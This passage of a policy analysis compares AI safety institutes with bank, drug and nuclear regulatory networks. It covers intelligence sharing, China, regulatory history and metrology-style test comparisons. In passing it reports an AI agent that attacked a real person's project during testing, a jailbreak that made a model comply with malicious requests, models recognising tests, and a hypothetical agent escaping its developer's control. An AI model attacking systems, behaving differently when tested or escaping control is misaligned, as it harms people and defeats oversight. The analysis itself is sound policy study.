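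Some allies may learn more in private. The NSA and its predecessors have shared intelligence with Britain's GCHQ since the 1940s, and Canada and Australia belong to the same arrangement, known as the Five Eyes. GCHQ includes the National Cyber Security Centre, which has published guidance with the UK institute on preparing for attacks with frontier AI. The benchmark could therefore reach the UK through a channel that already handles much more sensitive secrets. France, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Kenya and the EU are outside the Five Eyes, so four members of the AI network might know the threshold while the other six don't.

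### China outside the network

China signed the declaration at the 2023 Bletchley summit but has never belonged to the AI network. In February 2025 a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which they present as the country's counterpart to the foreign institutes. It began as a coalition whose members, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a government-linked research academy, have plenty of technical talent. But it is less clear than in Britain who would speak for the government if another country wanted to exchange test results.

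The network can study many Chinese models without their developers' cooperation, since companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have released models for anyone to download. Downloading these models doesn't give foreign testers access to unreleased models or to the results of the developers' own tests. Chinese testers have less access to the leading American models, which are closed and generally not offered in China.

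Beijing is tightening its own rules. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not foreigners' use of a model through a website or app, and it exempts technology already public through open-source releases.

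A foreign institute could therefore still test most of what it can test today. But a Chinese developer might need its government's permission to give an unreleased model to testers in Singapore, much as Anthropic needed the US government's in June. The Chinese ministry said that preventing misuse was one aim of the controls and that it expected most AI technology to remain freely exportable.

The American and Chinese governments have talked about AI but made little progress on testing. In May 2024 officials met in Geneva, where the Americans raised China's misuse of AI and the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither the meeting nor the agreement involved examining a model together. In July 2026 Chatham House saw promising signs of further talks but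 thought the race between the two countries would make it hard for them to agree on safety.

### Why a safety report is also intelligence

Secretive officials and a bad year for diplomacy are part of the trouble, but cooperation would be difficult even between well-meaning governments. When an institute tests whether a model can break into a power company, it measures both a danger and a strength. British officials could learn from Mythos finishing a 32-step attack in three of ten attempts that companies should prepare, but a foreign general could learn from the same result how good an American hacking tool had become.

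The US center's 2025 report on DeepSeek shows how easily a safety report can become a ranking of national competitors. The center found that, when testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Buyers in any country could use that finding. But the report also ranked Chinese and American models on software, science and hacking tasks, and the commerce secretary presented it as proof that American AI dominated. After that, a Chinese developer had little reason to see the center as a neutral laboratory for testing its next model.

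The problem is worse for some kinds of information than for others:

| Information | What a partner can do with it | What a rival can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a simulated attack | Decide whether to warn hospitals and power companies | How strong the model is |
| Elicitation methods | Run the test properly | How to get more out of its own models |
| A working jailbreak | Check whether other models have the same weakness | How to misuse the model |
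| Report of an agent that misbehaved | Watch for similar behavior | Something about the model's abilities, but mostly a warning |
| Statistical methods and test software | Compare results | Very little |

The July incident belongs in the fourth row. The UK institute's report that Mythos 5 had attacked a real person's project was embarrassing for Anthropic, but it would help a safety team in Shanghai about as much as one in San Francisco. If a Chinese agent did something similar, American companies would want to know too.

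Developers give away much of the strategic information themselves. Anthropic advertised the hacking ability of Mythos, and the UK institute published its test of the preview in April, so a rival could learn the model's approximate strength without intercepting an institute's email. Public sources reveal less about details such as which defenses failed, and about models that a company has not yet announced.

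The June order is also weaker evidence for the argument than it may seem, because the Commerce Department restricted access to the models, not the exchange of test reports. The department was worried about what foreigners could do with Mythos, and an institute could in principle share a finding without sharing the model. But the UK institute needs access to a model to produce findings of its own.

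### How nuclear safety came apart from weapons

Nuclear technology is at least as sensitive as frontier AI, yet rival states now discuss the safety of each other's power plants. In 1946, Congress passed a law that ended most nuclear cooperation, even with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the first atomic bombs. The two governments resumed cooperation in 1958, when Britain received an exemption from the law. By then, Britain had tested its own hydrogen bomb and had something to offer in return.

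Governments then gradually separated civil nuclear power from weapons. In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed sharing peaceful nuclear technology, and at a 1955 conference in Geneva, American, Soviet and other scientists presented reactor research that their governments had kept secret. The IAEA, founded in 1957, began safeguards inspections of civil facilities. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Commission both made weapons and regulated power plants until Congress abolished it in 1974. The NRC took over civil regulation, and the weapons work eventually went to the Department of Energy.

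Physics is part of the reason an engineer can explain why a reactor's cooling pump failed without revealing how to build a warhead. Most power reactors use uranium in which less than 5% is the type that splits easily, while bombs typically use about 90%. Getting from one to the other requires an enrichment plant, which is expensive and which inspectors can monitor.

The separation was far from complete in the Soviet Union. The reactor type at Chernobyl descended from reactors that made plutonium for bombs, and officials kept its faults secret. When operators inserted the control rods, the power could briefly rise instead of falling. Soviet engineers had seen this effect at another plant in 1983, but the staff at Chernobyl did not understand the danger. On 26 April 1986 the effect contributed to the explosion of the fourth reactor. The Soviet government acknowledged the accident two days later,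 after a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation.

Cooperation then moved quickly. In August, Soviet experts described the accident at length to foreign colleagues in Vienna, although they blamed the operators too much and the reactor's design too little. By late September, five months after the explosion, governments had adopted a treaty that requires its parties to notify other countries of an accident whose radiation could cross borders.

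The companies that ran the plants founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow in May 1989, during the Cold War. WANO works mainly through peer reviews, in which experienced staff from other plants spend a few weeks at a site, watch people work and tell the operator what to improve. It keeps the reports confidential so that operators can admit weaknesses without publicity. WANO cannot fine anyone or close a plant, and the public can't easily judge how well the reviews work. Its members nevertheless include operators in the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan.

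Governments followed with the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which opened for signature in 1994 and took effect in 1996. Member countries question one another's reports at a review meeting about every three years. The treaty covers only civil power plants on land, which leaves out submarines, warships and weapons factories. It also lets a country withhold information to protect national security. India and Pakistan, which tested nuclear weapons within weeks of each other in 1998, both joined.

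Chernobyl was one of several causes. The Soviet Union had already begun to open up under Mikhail Gorbachev, and by 1994 it no longer existed. Western governments were also paying to improve old Soviet-designed reactors, which gave their owners a reason to let foreigners in. Still, WANO shows that operators from opposing blocs could inspect each other's plants before the Cold War ended.

### Which parts of the separation AI lacks

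Low-enriched uranium can fuel a reactor but can't be used in a bomb without further enrichment, and AI has no equivalent. Fable 5 came closest, as the civil version of a model whose less restricted version was meant for a few trusted partners. But Fable was safe enough to sell only because of its safeguards, and a successful jailbreak can get around safeguards with text alone. The June order followed a claim that someone had done this.

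Safety tests of AI also tend to reveal more about military strength than safety checks of nuclear plants do. An NRC official can ask how often a backup generator fails to start, and the answer has no military value. The most urgent question about a frontier model is often how well it can hack, because the danger comes from the model working as intended. Reports of agents that ignore instructions are more like reports of generator failures, since no government wants such an agent, even in its own army.

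The institutions overlap as well. The NSA, which assigns the label to frontier models, also hacks foreign networks. According to Chatham House, Anthropic's engineers reportedly help it use Mythos in operations against adversaries. A foreign institute that sends the US center a result can't be sure who else will read it. The Atomic Energy Commission also combined such roles, and Congress didn't separate them until 28 years after the first atomic energy law. Congress could act faster on AI by giving the center a legal duty to keep foreign partners' information away from agencies that carry out attacks.

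The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, limits the spread of nuclear weapons. The treaty and its inspections allowed governments to discuss equipment such as pumps without reopening the question of weapons at every meeting. No comparable agreement between the major powers limits the military side of AI, so an AI safety exchange would have to proceed without one.

AI companies' interests also differ from those of nuclear operators. An electricity company in Ohio doesn't compete with one in Ukraine, but both suffer if a reactor explodes, because an accident can turn voters in other countries against nuclear power. In 1987, a year after Chernobyl, Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum, and Italy soon closed its plants. OpenAI and Alibaba compete for many of the same customers, so a scandal at one might send business to the other, though a large enough disaster would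 probably bring stricter rules for both.

These gaps make an AI version of the Convention on Nuclear Safety seem a long way off, but the 1986 treaty on reporting nuclear accidents is a more realistic model. The United States and China could promise to warn each other when an AI agent escapes its developer's control and attacks systems abroad. They would have to say what happened and how to recognize the agent, but they would not have to share its test results. Each side would sometimes be tempted to keep quiet, as Moscow was after Chernobyl, but the other might notice the attack anyway.

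### What security agencies bring

Many officials would argue that national security can help testing as well as hinder it. Presidents and prime ministers pay attention to intelligence chiefs. According to Butcher, the heads of Britain's three main intelligence agencies had reportedly warned ministers about hostile states and terrorists using AI before Narayan's October speech on AI security. American intelligence agencies received more than $100 billion in fiscal year 2024, and a tiny fraction of that would transform the US center.

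Security agencies also know things that civilian testers can't find out. A tester has to know which facts are secret and correct to judge whether a chatbot's answer about nuclear weapons is dangerous. In 2025 Anthropic and the US agency that maintains the nuclear stockpile developed a filter that correctly separated worrying questions from harmless ones 96% of the time in early tests. A university laboratory could not have properly checked the filter's accuracy. In November 2024 the US center set up a task force on such risks with the Defense and Energy Departments, the NSA and others.

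The strongest argument for security agencies is access. A developer may be more willing to show an unreleased model to an agency used to keeping secrets, especially if that agency can also warn it about attempts to steal the model. Governments can also use security powers that AI institutes lack. When American officials became alarmed in June, they used such a power to stop Mythos and Fable within hours, on evidence that Anthropic considered weak.

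RUSI accepts that frontier AI deserves some attention from security agencies. It worries that a few people will decide who may use the models, on terms nobody else can see, and that companies will bargain with the government one at a time. A developer that depends on military contracts or fears an export order has little leverage to refuse the government's demands.

The benefits also go mostly to one country at a time. An institute with close ties to its own intelligence agencies may test models better but share less of what it finds, particularly with members outside the Five Eyes. Even Britain, one of the United States' closest intelligence allies, couldn't get an exemption in June. The British government has since promised to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek common international safety standards, but the UK institute still needs American permission, or at least no American objection,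 to test the models those standards would cover.

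## Were the older networks ever this weak, and did their powers prevent failure?

The AI network first met in November 2024, while the Basel Committee is more than 50 years old. Age could explain much of the difference between them. If bank, drug and nuclear regulators also started with weak powers and poor measurements, the AI institutes may only need more time.

### Bank supervisors before they had a capital ratio

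On 26 June 1974 German officials closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a Cologne bank that had lost heavily on currency trading. The business day was over in Germany but not in New York, so some banks had already paid Herstatt in marks and never received the dollars it owed them. The central bank governors of the leading industrial countries set up the Basel Committee at the end of that year. According to its own history, the committee first met in February 1975. Its first agreement, the Concordat, followed the same year and divided responsibility for a bank's foreign offices between its home country and the host country.

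The Committee's members did not yet agree on how to measure a bank's strength. *Capital adequacy and the Basel Accord of 1988* (Goodhart, 2011) reports that the first papers they circulated showed considerable variation in their methods for setting capital requirements. The AI network has arguably done more on measurement in its first two years than the Committee had done by 1977, since it has run three joint tests and published guidance.

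*How Banking Crises Drive Capital Regulation* (Amrein, 2024) shows that some of the Committee's members also had little legal backing. Switzerland had minimum capital ratios from the mid-1930s, but the United States introduced statutory capital requirements only in the 1980s. The Bank of England supervised British banks without a legal mandate until 1979, and still had none when one of its officials, George Blunden, became the Committee's first chairman.

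This is an encouraging precedent for the UK institute, but the Bank of England had other ways to influence banks. They depended on it for access to the money markets, and a 1946 law let it give them binding directions with the Treasury's approval, although it never did. No AI institute controls anything that developers need every day. Informal control also had limits. In 1973 and 1974, smaller lenders that the Bank barely supervised ran into trouble, and it had to organize a rescue. Parliament passed a banking law in 1979, partly because a 1977 European directive required every member state to have a procedure for authorizing banks. In this case international cooperation helped create domestic powers, but through binding European law, which neither the Basel Committee nor the AI network can make.

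The Basel Committee took 13 years to agree on a capital standard. The standard's central idea was to weight loans by risk, which a committee of the European Economic Community had already done. That committee's weights were 0% for loans to member states' governments, 20% for loans to banks and 100% for most others. A bank that lent £100 million to each kind of borrower would have risk-weighted assets of £120 million. The Basel standard of 1988 used similar weights and required capital of at least 8% of risk-weighted assets, so the bank would need £9.6 million.

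Reaching political agreement was harder than calculating the ratio. In 1983 Congress demanded higher capital at American banks and pressed for international rules because it feared those banks would lose business to foreign banks with less capital, especially Japanese ones. In 1984 Paul Volcker, the head of the Federal Reserve, proposed a minimum ratio of 5% to the other governors, who rejected it. The United States and Britain agreed on their own standard without the Committee in January 1987 and brought in Japan later that year. The other members then risked having no say over a rule that covered the world's main financial centers, and they reached agreement by December. The 8% was a compromise. Amrein cites earlier suggestions of 10% and 9%, and most banks already had between 7% and 10%.

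The network helped measurement mature, but the method came from national and European officials, and two powerful members, Britain and the United States, pushed the others to move faster. The British and American AI institutes could try something similar by agreeing on a common test and inviting others to adopt it. They would lack the threat that made the 1987 deal effective, which was that Britain and the United States could apply their capital rule to foreign banks that wanted to operate in London or New York.

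### Drug laws before reliable trials

American drug law was weak for decades. *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years* (Meadows, 2006) reports that the 1906 law did not require companies to submit anything before selling a drug, and the government had to prove that a label was false. A 1912 amendment against fraudulent claims also required the government to prove that the seller intended to deceive. In a case against the maker of Banbar, a diabetes remedy made from horsetail weed, the government showed the jury death certificates of people who had taken it, but the jury sided with the seller.

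After 107 people, many of them children, died from a poisonous ingredient in a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, Congress passed a law in 1938 that made companies show a drug was safe before selling it. But approval was automatic if the FDA did not act in time. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of European babies, Congress required companies to prove that a drug worked and replaced automatic approval with a specific decision by the FDA. The FDA therefore got its main power over drugs 56 years after the first federal drug law.

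Good methods for measuring whether drugs work came later still. The best-known early randomized trial, of streptomycin for tuberculosis, was published in Britain in 1948. Four of the 55 patients who received the drug died within six months, compared with 14 of the 52 who did not. An FDA official told Meadows that controlled trials were still developing when the 1962 law made them a condition of sale. According to the FDA, in 1966 it commissioned a review of whether 4,000 drugs it had approved on safety alone were effective. By 1984 it had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective.

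The United States passed a strict drug law before the science of drug testing was mature, and the law gave companies a reason to run better trials. A burden of proof on AI developers might work similarly, although it is easier to design a trial for one illness than a test for everything people might do with a frontier model.

### A British drug committee without legal powers

Britain tried something much closer to an AI institute. Until the early 1960s, a British manufacturer could sell a drug without satisfying any independent body that it was safe, as the Labour politician Richard Crossman complained in a 1963 statement quoted by Social Audit. The government planned a law but did not want action on safety to wait for it, so it announced a voluntary scheme. Two of its advisers had objected that such a scheme would not meet the need (Hansard, 1963).

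The result was the Committee on Safety of Drugs, a group of unpaid doctors with a small paid staff. Its decisions had no legal force, but manufacturers agreed to submit new drugs and accept its verdicts, and they kept to the agreement, according to The Spectator's *Living with Drugs*. The Spectator (1970) called the committee a remarkable organization and worried that politicians would replace it with something more conventional. Statutory licensing replaced the voluntary system in 1971, under the Medicines Act that Parliament had passed in 1968.

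After studying the costs of regulation, including delays to clinical trials, the economists Hartley and Maynard (1982) discussed a return to the old scheme of voluntary approval. The drug industry, which had an interest in lighter rules, had set up their publisher, the Office of Health Economics. Still, the voluntary committee's record suggests that expert testers can influence an industry without a statute.

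The drug companies agreed to accept a refusal from the committee, whereas AI developers have mostly agreed to let an institute examine a model and have kept the decision to release it. British drug companies also expected a law, and their main customer, the National Health Service, belonged to the government that had appointed the committee. After thalidomide, a company that ignored the committee would have had trouble persuading doctors to prescribe its products. The UK institute works without most of this pressure, and the government's 2024 promise of legislation has not yet produced a law to replace it.

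By the time the ICH began in 1990, regulators in the United States, Europe and Japan could all refuse to approve a drug. Lönngren, who later ran the EMA, traces the plan for the ICH to a World Health Organization conference in Paris in 1989. The European Community had spent the 1980s harmonizing its members' drug rules, so a smaller group of countries had already tried harmonization.

### Reactor licenses before risk estimates

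The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gave the US Atomic Energy Commission control over private reactors before engineers had much experience of running them. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) explains that the commission had to judge applications case by case because the technology was too new for universal standards. In 1956 the chairman of its safety advisers told Congress that deciding whether a hazard was acceptably low was "a matter of competent judgment". Anyone licensing AI models today would be in much the same position.

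The United States published the final version of its Reactor Safety Study in October 1975, more than 20 years after the licensing law. The NRC calls it the world's first full-scale probabilistic risk assessment. The study concluded that reactors were much less dangerous than fires, dam failures or plane crashes. Critics doubted that the data supported this, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the study's summary. Two months later, half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted.

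At Three Mile Island in 1979, a relief valve stuck open, and the operators misread the signs and reduced the flow of emergency cooling water. Similar valve failures had happened at Beznau in Switzerland in 1974 and at Davis-Besse in Ohio in 1977, without serious damage. According to Walker and Wellock, the NRC recognized only afterwards that nobody had collected and passed on what other plants had learned. The IAEA had existed since 1957, but governments put far more effort into exchanging reports of such failures after the accident. In 1982 the IAEA began sending teams of foreign experts to review how plants were run. Chernobyl then led to WANO and the Convention on Nuclear Safety.

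### Which came first?

| Field | Domestic legal powers | Measurement | International cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | United States 1860s, Switzerland 1930s, Britain 1979 | Common capital ratio in 1988 | Basel Committee in 1974 |
| Medicines | United States 1906, much stronger in 1938 and 1962; Britain 1968 | Early randomized trials in the 1940s; American law required controlled studies from 1962 | ICH in 1990 |
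| Nuclear power | United States 1954 | First full risk study in 1975 | IAEA in 1957, much closer cooperation after 1979 and 1986 |
| AI | South Korea and the EU in 2026; none in most member countries | First shared guidance on automated tests in 2026 | AI network in 2024 |

In all three older fields, important members had legal powers before they cooperated closely. Britain's bank supervisor, the clearest exception, got its statute within five years. Measurement came before close cooperation less consistently. Drug regulators had good trials before the ICH, nuclear regulators had a disputed risk study before their closest cooperation, and bank supervisors agreed on a ratio only after years of meetings.

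Poor measurement is therefore no reason to dismiss the AI network, but its lack of powers is more unusual. Three histories can't prove that regulators need powers before they form a network. Governments may have regulated their own banks and factories before meeting foreign regulators simply because trade in financial services and manufactured goods grew slowly. Frontier models were available worldwide almost as soon as they existed, so governments had a good reason to cooperate early. But the older networks could use powers their members already had, while most AI institutes will have to get theirs from legislatures that may see little urgency in helping an international network.

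Failures strengthened the older networks far more than age did. Bank failures led to the Basel Committee, and later failures exposed gaps in its rules. In 1982 the Luxembourg arm of Banco Ambrosiano, an Italian bank, collapsed, and neither Italy nor Luxembourg accepted responsibility for it. The Committee revised its Concordat the following year. Drug and nuclear law developed in a similar way, after medicines poisoned children and caused birth defects and after reactors melted down. Anyone who expects the AI network to mature in the same way is partly predicting accidents, and hoping that they will be small enough to recover from but large enough to make legislators act.

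### The banks that met the standard

The older networks also looked weaker in 2008 than they do now. That autumn Britain's government began putting money into the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) to prevent its collapse, and had put in £45.5 billion by the end of 2009. The bank's regulator, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), later investigated its own part in the failure. According to the FSA's *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011), the international capital rules were "severely deficient", though regulators had considered them state of the art. RBS had capital of about 2% of its risk-weighted assets at the end of 2007, using the definition of capital that supervisors adopted after the crisis. The new rules would require a similar bank to have at least 9.5% in normal times, including buffers, or face limits on its dividends.

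Part of the trouble was value at risk, a measure that uses past prices to estimate how much a bank's trading portfolio could lose on all but its worst days. Since the 1990s the Basel Committee had allowed banks to use their own value-at-risk models to calculate the capital they needed against trading losses.

Suppose a portfolio's daily gains and losses had a standard deviation of 0.5% over the past year. If they follow a bell curve, losses will exceed about 1.2% (2.33 × 0.5%) on only one day in a hundred. If markets become four times as volatile, that threshold rises to about 4.7%. A bank that uses this calculation to set its capital after a calm year will have too little when trouble starts, and so will every other bank that uses the same method. Real markets also produce extreme losses more often than a bell curve predicts.

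*The Turner Review*, which the FSA published in 2009, called these measures faulty and showed how little capital they required. At one large bank in 2007, trading assets made up 57% of all assets, but the capital requirement for market risk was only 0.1% of those trading assets. At that rate, a bank with £100 billion of trading assets would need £100 million of capital for them, and a 0.1% fall in their price would wipe out that capital. The mathematics also made it harder for directors to judge the risks and falsely reassured them that they could ignore other warning signs, such as rapid growth.

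The network had therefore spread a bad measure as efficiently as it might have a good one. The FSA's managers even gave lower priority to supervising capital and cash, partly because they believed the Basel rules would keep banks sound. The ten AI institutes would face the same danger, the monoculture Thurnherr warned about, if they all adopted one test that models had learned to recognize.

Weak supervision added to the problems with the rules. British politicians repeatedly asked for a "light touch". In 2005 the FSA's chairman assured Tony Blair, the prime minister, that the agency used only a fraction of the resources that American regulators devoted to banks of similar size. In 2007 RBS joined a takeover of ABN AMRO, a Dutch bank that had given it two folders and a CD of information. The FSA did not have to approve the deal and never formally considered its risks, though the inquiry thought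 a determined regulator could arguably have stopped the deal by other means.

A regulator that investigates itself has reason to blame shared international rules, so these findings need outside support. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded in 2011 that American regulators had ample power in many areas and chose not to use it, although its four Republican appointees dissented. Canadian banks followed the same Basel standards, and none of them needed government capital. Canada's supervisor had set higher capital minimums than Basel did and also capped the banks' total borrowing. The Basel standards thus left room for a careful national regulator to do better, but they were not strict enough to make up for a careless one.

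### Japan's regulator before Fukushima

Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency had strong legal powers and sometimes used them. In 2002, after the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) admitted faking a leak test, the agency ordered the company to keep one reactor at Fukushima Daiichi shut for a year. But the agency belonged to the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power.

A commission appointed by Japan's parliament reported in 2012 that the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident had human causes and that TEPCO, the plant's operator, had captured its regulators. Both the company and the regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power to the plant. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers calculated that a wave could reach 15.7 meters, well above the ground under the reactors. The company gave the nuclear safety agency that figure on 7 March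 2011, four days before the tsunami.

Cooperation with other regulators did not make up for the agency's weakness. After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, the NRC required American plants to prepare for losing large parts of their equipment. Japanese officials learned about these measures but did not pass them on to TEPCO. The commission thought the measures might have prevented the accident. An IAEA team that reviewed the agency in 2007 suggested making its independence clearer in law but considered it independent in practice.

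*Lessons From Fukushima*, which compares four investigations of the disaster, describes "enormous mistrust" among their sponsors, each of whom expected the others' results to be biased. The parliamentary commission also disagreed with other investigators over whether the earthquake could have damaged safety equipment before the tsunami arrived. The evidence that TEPCO and its regulator prepared badly for a large tsunami doesn't depend on who is right about the earthquake.

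The United States had already faced a similar problem with its Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and licensed reactors. In the 1950s the commission allowed a company to build an experimental reactor near Detroit despite its safety advisers' reservations, and part of the core melted in 1966. When tests in the early 1970s cast doubt on emergency cooling systems, the commission tried to keep the results quiet, even from the congressional committee that oversaw it, according to Walker and Wellock. By 1974 supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that different agencies should promote and regulate it (NRC's *Our History*).

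AI institutes have conflicts of the same kind. The US center belongs to the Commerce Department, which has a program to sell American AI abroad, and the UK institute's parent department is responsible for growing the British AI industry. Giving either body legal powers while leaving it in its current department would repeat part of the Japanese arrangement. The UK institute published a detailed account of its own test going wrong in July 2026, which is a good sign, but a new minister could end this openness.

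Legal powers were still useful after these failures. In September 2012 Japan replaced the agency with a more independent regulator, which could refuse to let reactors restart until they met new standards. A year later no Japanese reactor was running. Bank supervisors raised capital requirements and enforced them. A voluntary body could have made the same recommendations after either disaster, but companies facing large costs could have rejected them. The failures are a reason to ask for independence and better measurement as well as legal powers.

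### What could remove each difference?

Time will narrow only some of the differences between AI testing and the older fields, because those differences have several causes.

| Difference | What could remove it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Institutes run the same test differently | Time and joint work | Three institutes traced most of a gap in math scores within two months |
| Few records link test scores to real harm | Time, if somebody collects the records | Drug and reactor records grew as people used the products |
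| Most institutes cannot demand a model | Legislation | The EU and South Korea have already given public authorities powers over developers |
| Institutes cannot freely share companies' secrets | Legislation | Congress solved a similar problem for the FDA in 2012 |
| The US center has little money and no duty to publish | Legislation | Congress controls its budget and could define its duties |
| Results soon describe an old model | Nothing fully; continuous supervision would help | Developers can improve software within weeks |
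| Models may recognize a test | Research, with no guarantee of success | The problem may grow as models become more capable |
| American agencies test first, and their threshold is secret | Agreement between governments | The White House made and reversed its September request without a new law |
| China is outside the network | Agreement between governments | Each side gains from knowing more about the other's models than it reveals |

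Reproducibility is one of the differences that time can reduce, because institutes already know how to find many of their errors. But the problem may not disappear completely. Twenty-five years after the first Basel standard, banks' own models still gave noticeably different results for the same loans. An institute can still use an imperfect measurement if it knows roughly how large the error is.

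The validity of evaluations is harder to compare with the early problems of older networks. Part of the problem resembles drug testing in the 1940s, when doctors had the basic idea of a controlled trial but few good results. Records of real attacks and accidents would let institutes check whether high scores predict harm. But drug testing had no equivalent of evaluation awareness, because a drug can't detect a test and behave differently. Researchers may find a way around this, perhaps by examining a model's internal workings, but models will improve over time along with the tests.

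The concentration of developers in the United States is hard to place in the table. It comes from investment, talent and chips more than from the technology, and foreign institutes can already test strong open-weight models from other countries. No law in Canada or Kenya could create a frontier developer. Laws that regulate market access can compensate, as the EU's do, but only where the market is large enough that developers won't leave.

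Even the differences that legislation could remove may last a long time. The EU took a little over two years to go from a final text to enforcement, and Britain took about eight to go from a voluntary drug committee to statutory licensing. Either would be quick by the Basel Committee's standards, but a developer working at Google's pace in the autumn of 2026 could release dozens of models in two years. Legislators would do better to set duties in law that apply to any model, such as giving testers access and reporting incidents, and leave the choice of tests to a body that can revise them.

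Rivalry can also push governments toward common rules. Congress wanted an international capital standard in the 1980s because stricter rules at home put American banks at a disadvantage against Japanese ones. If Congress made American AI developers pay for demanding tests, they would have a similar reason to want foreign competitors to face the same tests. The United States might then move toward a shared standard even while keeping its best hacking models to itself. American developers now face few such costs at home, so they have little reason to ask for a shared standard.

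## Which other international bodies resemble the AI institutes more closely?

Bank, drug and nuclear regulators can all order a company to stop. Most AI institutes can't, so they may have more to learn from bodies that have cooperated for decades without that power. National measurement institutes maintain their countries' standards for units such as the kilogram and compare them with those of other countries. The World Health Organization (WHO) coordinates laboratories that track the flu virus. Computer emergency response teams warn one another about attacks and software flaws, many through an association called FIRST. The table compares these bodies on the five conditions that helped the regulatory networks.

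| Condition | Measurement institutes | WHO flu network | Emergency teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power | None over companies | None; national regulators license the vaccines | Usually none over companies |
| Something to exchange | Certificates that other countries accept | Virus samples and laboratory results | Warnings about attacks and flaws |
| Stable object | Yes, often for decades | No, so the network reviews it on fixed dates | No, so a warning may be useful only for days |
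| Agreed measure | Yes, with stated uncertainty | Mostly, through shared laboratory tests | Less important, because a warning can help without a score |
| Compatible interests | Strong, because trade depends on it | Strong until vaccines are scarce | Strong among defenders, weaker between governments that hack each other |

### One object, many laboratories

When the AI network put "measurement" in its name, it moved closer to the first of these groups. Some of its members already belonged to it. The US center is part of NIST, which is also the American measurement institute, and France's INESIA includes the French one, LNE. In 2024 an LNE scientist spoke about controlling generative AI through better measurement at a meeting of institute directors, as BIPM's *NMI Directors’ Workshop Highlights AI as a Key Topic for Metrology* (2024) reported. (BIPM is the International Bureau of Weights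 and Measures, near Paris.)

In October 1999, institutes from 38 countries signed an arrangement to recognize one another's measurement standards and calibration certificates. By January 2021 it covered 258 institutes (BIPM, *Revised CIPM MRA documents*, 2021). Its text describes a technical arrangement between the institutes' directors that creates no binding obligations in national or international law (CIPM, *Mutual recognition of national measurement standards and of calibration and measurement certificates*, 1999). Governments can base trade and regulatory agreements on the arrangement.

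The institutes earn this recognition by measuring the same thing and publishing how far apart they are. BIPM's *Measurement comparisons in the CIPM MRA* (2021) sets out the procedure:

1. A committee of specialists chooses what to compare. One institute, the pilot, writes the protocol and organizes the exercise. In one BIPM comparison, the object is a sensor for forces of up to 1,000 kilonewtons, about the weight of 100 metric tons.

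2. The object travels from one laboratory to the next, normally for no more than 18 months in total. Each laboratory uses its own equipment and methods, because the purpose is to compare what the institutes actually do.

3. Each laboratory reports its result within six weeks, with an estimate of its uncertainty. The pilot leaves out any result that lacks one.

4. If a result looks wrong, the pilot asks the laboratory to check its arithmetic but doesn't say how large the difference is or in which direction. If the laboratory finds no mistake, the result stands. It can't withdraw a bad result unless something else was to blame, such as a damaged object.

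5. The participants agree on a reference value. BIPM publishes each laboratory's deviation from that value under the laboratory's name.

Suppose five laboratories weigh the same steel cylinder and find it heavier than a kilogram by 40, 42, 43, 45 and 60 micrograms. If the protocol uses the median, the reference value is 43, and the last laboratory's result is 17 micrograms too high. If the uncertainty of that difference is 10 micrograms, the result is inconsistent with the others. If the uncertainty is 25, the result is consistent with them, but customers can see that this laboratory is less precise.

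An institute that can't explain a significant deviation must withdraw the affected service from a public list or report a larger uncertainty. If its plan to fix the problem fails within six months, its regional organization asks for the service to be grayed out on the list. Although no law is involved, this is a real penalty because customers and foreign regulators use the list to decide whose certificates to accept.

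The AI institutes could copy most of this procedure now, and the blind check in the fourth step would be especially useful. In the 2024 math test, the institutes compared their code to find out why Singapore's score was low. Comparing code was a good way to fix the error, but it couldn't show how often an institute working alone would have caught it.

### What would AI institutes pass around?

A steel cylinder is the same in Tokyo as in Toronto. The AI institutes would need something equally fixed, and there are several candidates:

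| Object | What it would test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A downloadable model | The whole testing process | It may be much weaker than current models |
| A closed model on the developer's servers | Work on current models | The developer may change the system between tests |
| A fixed set of model responses | Grading | It says nothing about elicitation |
| A model with a deliberately planted flaw | The ability to find hidden problems | Natural flaws may be harder to find |

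The closed model is the least suitable. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, sent the same request to six OpenAI model names over two months and recorded 69,600 responses. OpenAI attached an identifier to each response, meant to show which configuration had produced it. Even the most stable name, a dated version from May 2024, returned 37 different identifiers, and the most common appeared in only 19% of responses. This doesn't prove that the model's behavior changed, because OpenAI hasn't explained exactly what the identifiers mean. But an institute in another country couldn't use them to confirm that it was testing the same system.

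Ristea and Mavroudis suggest two remedies. Outsiders could regularly probe a model for changes in its answers. They wouldn't need permission, but a developer that recognized the probes could tune a changed model to pass them. Alternatively, the developer could run the model on secure hardware that signs every response with proof of the exact configuration. This would give much stronger evidence, but it would require the developer's cooperation and expensive engineering.

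A downloadable model avoids this problem, provided the institutes also fix the software and settings around it. The model's age matters little because the exercise assesses the institutes rather than the model. An institute that misconfigures Llama 3.1 will probably misconfigure newer models too. But skill with a chatbot from 2024 is weak evidence of skill with an agent from 2026, so the institutes would have to repeat the exercise with newer models, as measurement institutes repeat their own comparisons.

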